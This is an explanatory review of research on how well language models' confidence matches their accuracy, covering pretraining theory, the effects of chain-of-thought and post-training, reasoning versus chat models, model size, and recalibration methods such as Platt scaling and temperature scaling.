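Nobody trains a pretrained model to make the agreement among its answers match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this can happen anyway. They group all possible answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If B(z) is the group of answer z, the model's probability for group k on question x is

$$\pi(k\mid x)=\sum_{z:\,B(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

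The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the model counts as correct if that group contains the right answer.

Suppose the leading group has a probability of 0.7 on one set of questions but is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its confidence to 0.6 by multiplying the probability of every answer in that group by 0.64 and then rescaling all its probabilities to add up to 1. This would reduce its average log loss on these questions by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower its loss.

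They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes its first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but not for a mathematics problem that the model has to work through step by step.

To test the theory, the researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question. Pretrained models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale.

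Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, made pretrained models underconfident on mathematics. Suppose that for every problem, 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach different wrong ones. The most common answer is always right, so its confidence of 0.6 is too low, though 0.6 is about right for a single solution picked at random from the 50.

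The team also trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to predict the distribution of the models' own answers. Calibration was poor where this prediction was difficult, which was for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's direct, full-sentence answers. Being small seems to have hurt calibration only in the second case.

### What happens after pretraining

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chat model by post-training it. Post-training usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people prefer.

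GPT-4 is an early example of post-training making calibration worse. OpenAI reported that the pretrained model was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and that post-training reduced its calibration significantly. Its average accuracy on multiple-choice exams was about the same before and after post-training. Since OpenAI compared two versions of one model, size cannot explain the drop in calibration.

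One possible explanation is the training objective. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. But if each correct answer earns a reward of 1, a model that samples its answers from those probabilities earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that always answers A earns 0.70, so reinforcement learning favours complete confidence.

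Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The pretrained version and the version with only instruction tuning, which still minimises log loss, were better calibrated than the third. The third version was also trained with DPO, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and it was significantly miscalibrated.

The chat format may account for part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer presented as their own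 than in the same answer from a user. It also attributes the problem to benchmarks that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal.

### Reasoning models and difficult questions

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o3, with six chat models. The researchers registered their plans in advance and asked every model to state its confidence as a number. Across all questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

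The table averages their results within each group of models. On HaluEval, models give their confidence in an answer that the researchers supply, so accuracy is fixed.

| Questions | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, chat | ECE, reasoning | ECE, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ (science) | 97% | 95% | 6% | 7% |
| SAT (reading) | 97% | 92% | 14% | 16% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 85% | 80% | 10% | 12% |
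| LSAT (logic) | 75% | 45% | 19% | 40% |
| LifeEval (lifespans) | 54% | 53% | 4% | 15% |
| HaluEval (supplied answers) | 52% | 52% | 15% | 20% |

On the logic questions, the more accurate models were mostly better calibrated. The four models that got more than 95% right had ECEs of 1% to 15%. The other seven, including two reasoning models, got less than half right and had ECEs of 32% to 57%.

LifeEval, which the team designed for this study, removes most of that difference in accuracy. A model predicts the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age will die, and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The team calculated the true probability from official life tables. The reasoning and chat models' predictions were about equally good, but average confidence was 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. Stated confidence also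 correlated much more strongly with the true probability for the reasoning models (0.94) than for the chat models (0.48).

Memorised data could have improved calibration on LifeEval. In more than half the answers from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3, an automated check found strong signs that the model had memorised the life tables. But it found almost no such signs for Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, whose ECE was only 4.0%.

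These groups also differ in size, developer and training data. DeepSeek's R1 and its chat model V3 allow a closer comparison because the company built both from the same pretrained model. R1 had the lower ECE on five of the six question sets, including logic (5% versus 32%) and LifeEval (3% versus 12%). On the true-or-false questions, its ECE was one percentage point higher. Post-training can therefore improve or harm the calibration of stated confidence without changing the model's size.

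Difficulty also had a large effect on calibration. When the guess had to be within one year, models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect in people. Michael and colleagues explain that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

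### Size in chat models

The same mechanism can make larger models look better calibrated. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task tested. Accuracy rose with size in every model family, so ECE fell. If stated confidence stays at 90% while accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, ECE drops from 40% to 10%, even though the larger model is no better at recognising its mistakes.

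Two Llama 3.1 chat models in the study by Michael and colleagues, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, mostly fit this account. The larger model had a lower ECE on five of the six question sets. On the true-or-false questions, for example, it was 9 points more accurate but only 5 points more confident. On the sixth set, LifeEval, it was 5 points more accurate but 12 points more confident, and its ECE was higher.

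Agreement among sampled answers can behave differently, because it tends to rise with model size. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models that answer questions about medical images. The questions came from three collections of mostly radiology images. Confidence was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. The table gives calibration error with equal-mass bins.

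| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 56.2% | 86.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.3% |
| InternVL3 | 2 billion | 55.4% | 77.4% | 23.1% |
| InternVL3 | 8 billion | 61.8% | 81.1% | 20.2% |
| InternVL3 | 38 billion | 54.9% | 76.7% | 23.7% |
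| LLaVA-NeXT | 7 billion | 43.4% | 64.0% | 22.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 34 billion | 47.2% | 75.1% | 29.3% |

Every model was overconfident. The larger LLaVA-NeXT was 4 points more accurate than the smaller one but 11 points more confident. InternVL3 also became worse calibrated at 38 billion parameters, because its accuracy fell more than its confidence did.

Byun and colleagues also compared model sizes on different types of question. From 2 billion to 7 or 8 billion parameters, calibration improved slightly in 4 of 6 comparisons, with an average change in error of −0.2 percentage points. From 7 or 8 billion to 30 billion or more, it worsened in 5 of 9, with an average change of +2.2 points. These counts do not establish a trend, because there were few models and the same ones appeared in several comparisons, but greater size did not eliminate the overconfidence.

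*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that increasing model size can harm calibration. It compared three models on difficult multiple-choice questions, using only the 1,436 questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. Each model therefore had the same accuracy, 54.3%, which removed the benefit that larger models normally get from higher accuracy. On these questions, the Brier score worsened as model size increased. But the Brier score also includes refinement, so the result does not isolate calibration, and the selection leaves mostly very easy and very hard questions.

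A broader comparison, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), found instead that larger models' confidence estimates held up slightly better when the wording changed. The trend was often inconsistent between models and between ways of estimating confidence.

### Recalibration with and without probabilities

Many commercial chat models give users only text. Such a user can still ask for a stated confidence or sample several answers, and then correct the resulting number on labelled questions. Byun and colleagues tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression this way. For stated confidence, averaged over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found:

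| Questions | ECE before | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed (such as yes or no) | 24.3% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Open | 41.9% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

With equal-mass bins, the remaining error was about 10%, so the ECE figures may be too low. Changing the prompt helped much less. The best prompt for stated confidence, which asks for several candidate answers, still left an ECE of 35.6% on open questions.

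The corrected confidences are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Byun and colleagues measured this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's stated confidence on open questions was 0.71 before and after both corrections. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, Platt scaling can only replace it with the model's average accuracy. This is a practical problem because chat models in the study by Michael and colleagues rounded 91% of their stated confidences to a multiple of 5%.

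Better separation of correct from incorrect answers requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a score for how well an answer was grounded in the image, which they measured by altering the image and checking how the output changed. This raised AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average across all eight models, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions. The method requires extra runs of the model, and it sometimes lowered AUROC slightly on closed questions.

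A correction that works on one task may also fail on another. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, the best temperature for Gemma3-4B was 3.24 on science questions and 57.8 on TruthfulQA, which uses common misconceptions as wrong answers. A temperature of 57.8 changes a single stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.51. No temperature can lower that confidence below 0.5, however often the model is wrong, but Platt scaling can because it also adds a constant to the logit.

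If option probabilities are available, temperature scaling can undo much of the harm that post-training does to calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF models on three evaluations. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that temperature scaling cannot fix.

A well-calibrated pretrained model can serve as the reference for recalibrating another model, even without labelled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that this lowered the ECE of GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%, with the much smaller Gemma-3-12B as the reference. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B with instruction tuning and DPO, ECE on medical exam questions fell from 25.2% to 5.4%. The method worked better when the reference model was better calibrated.
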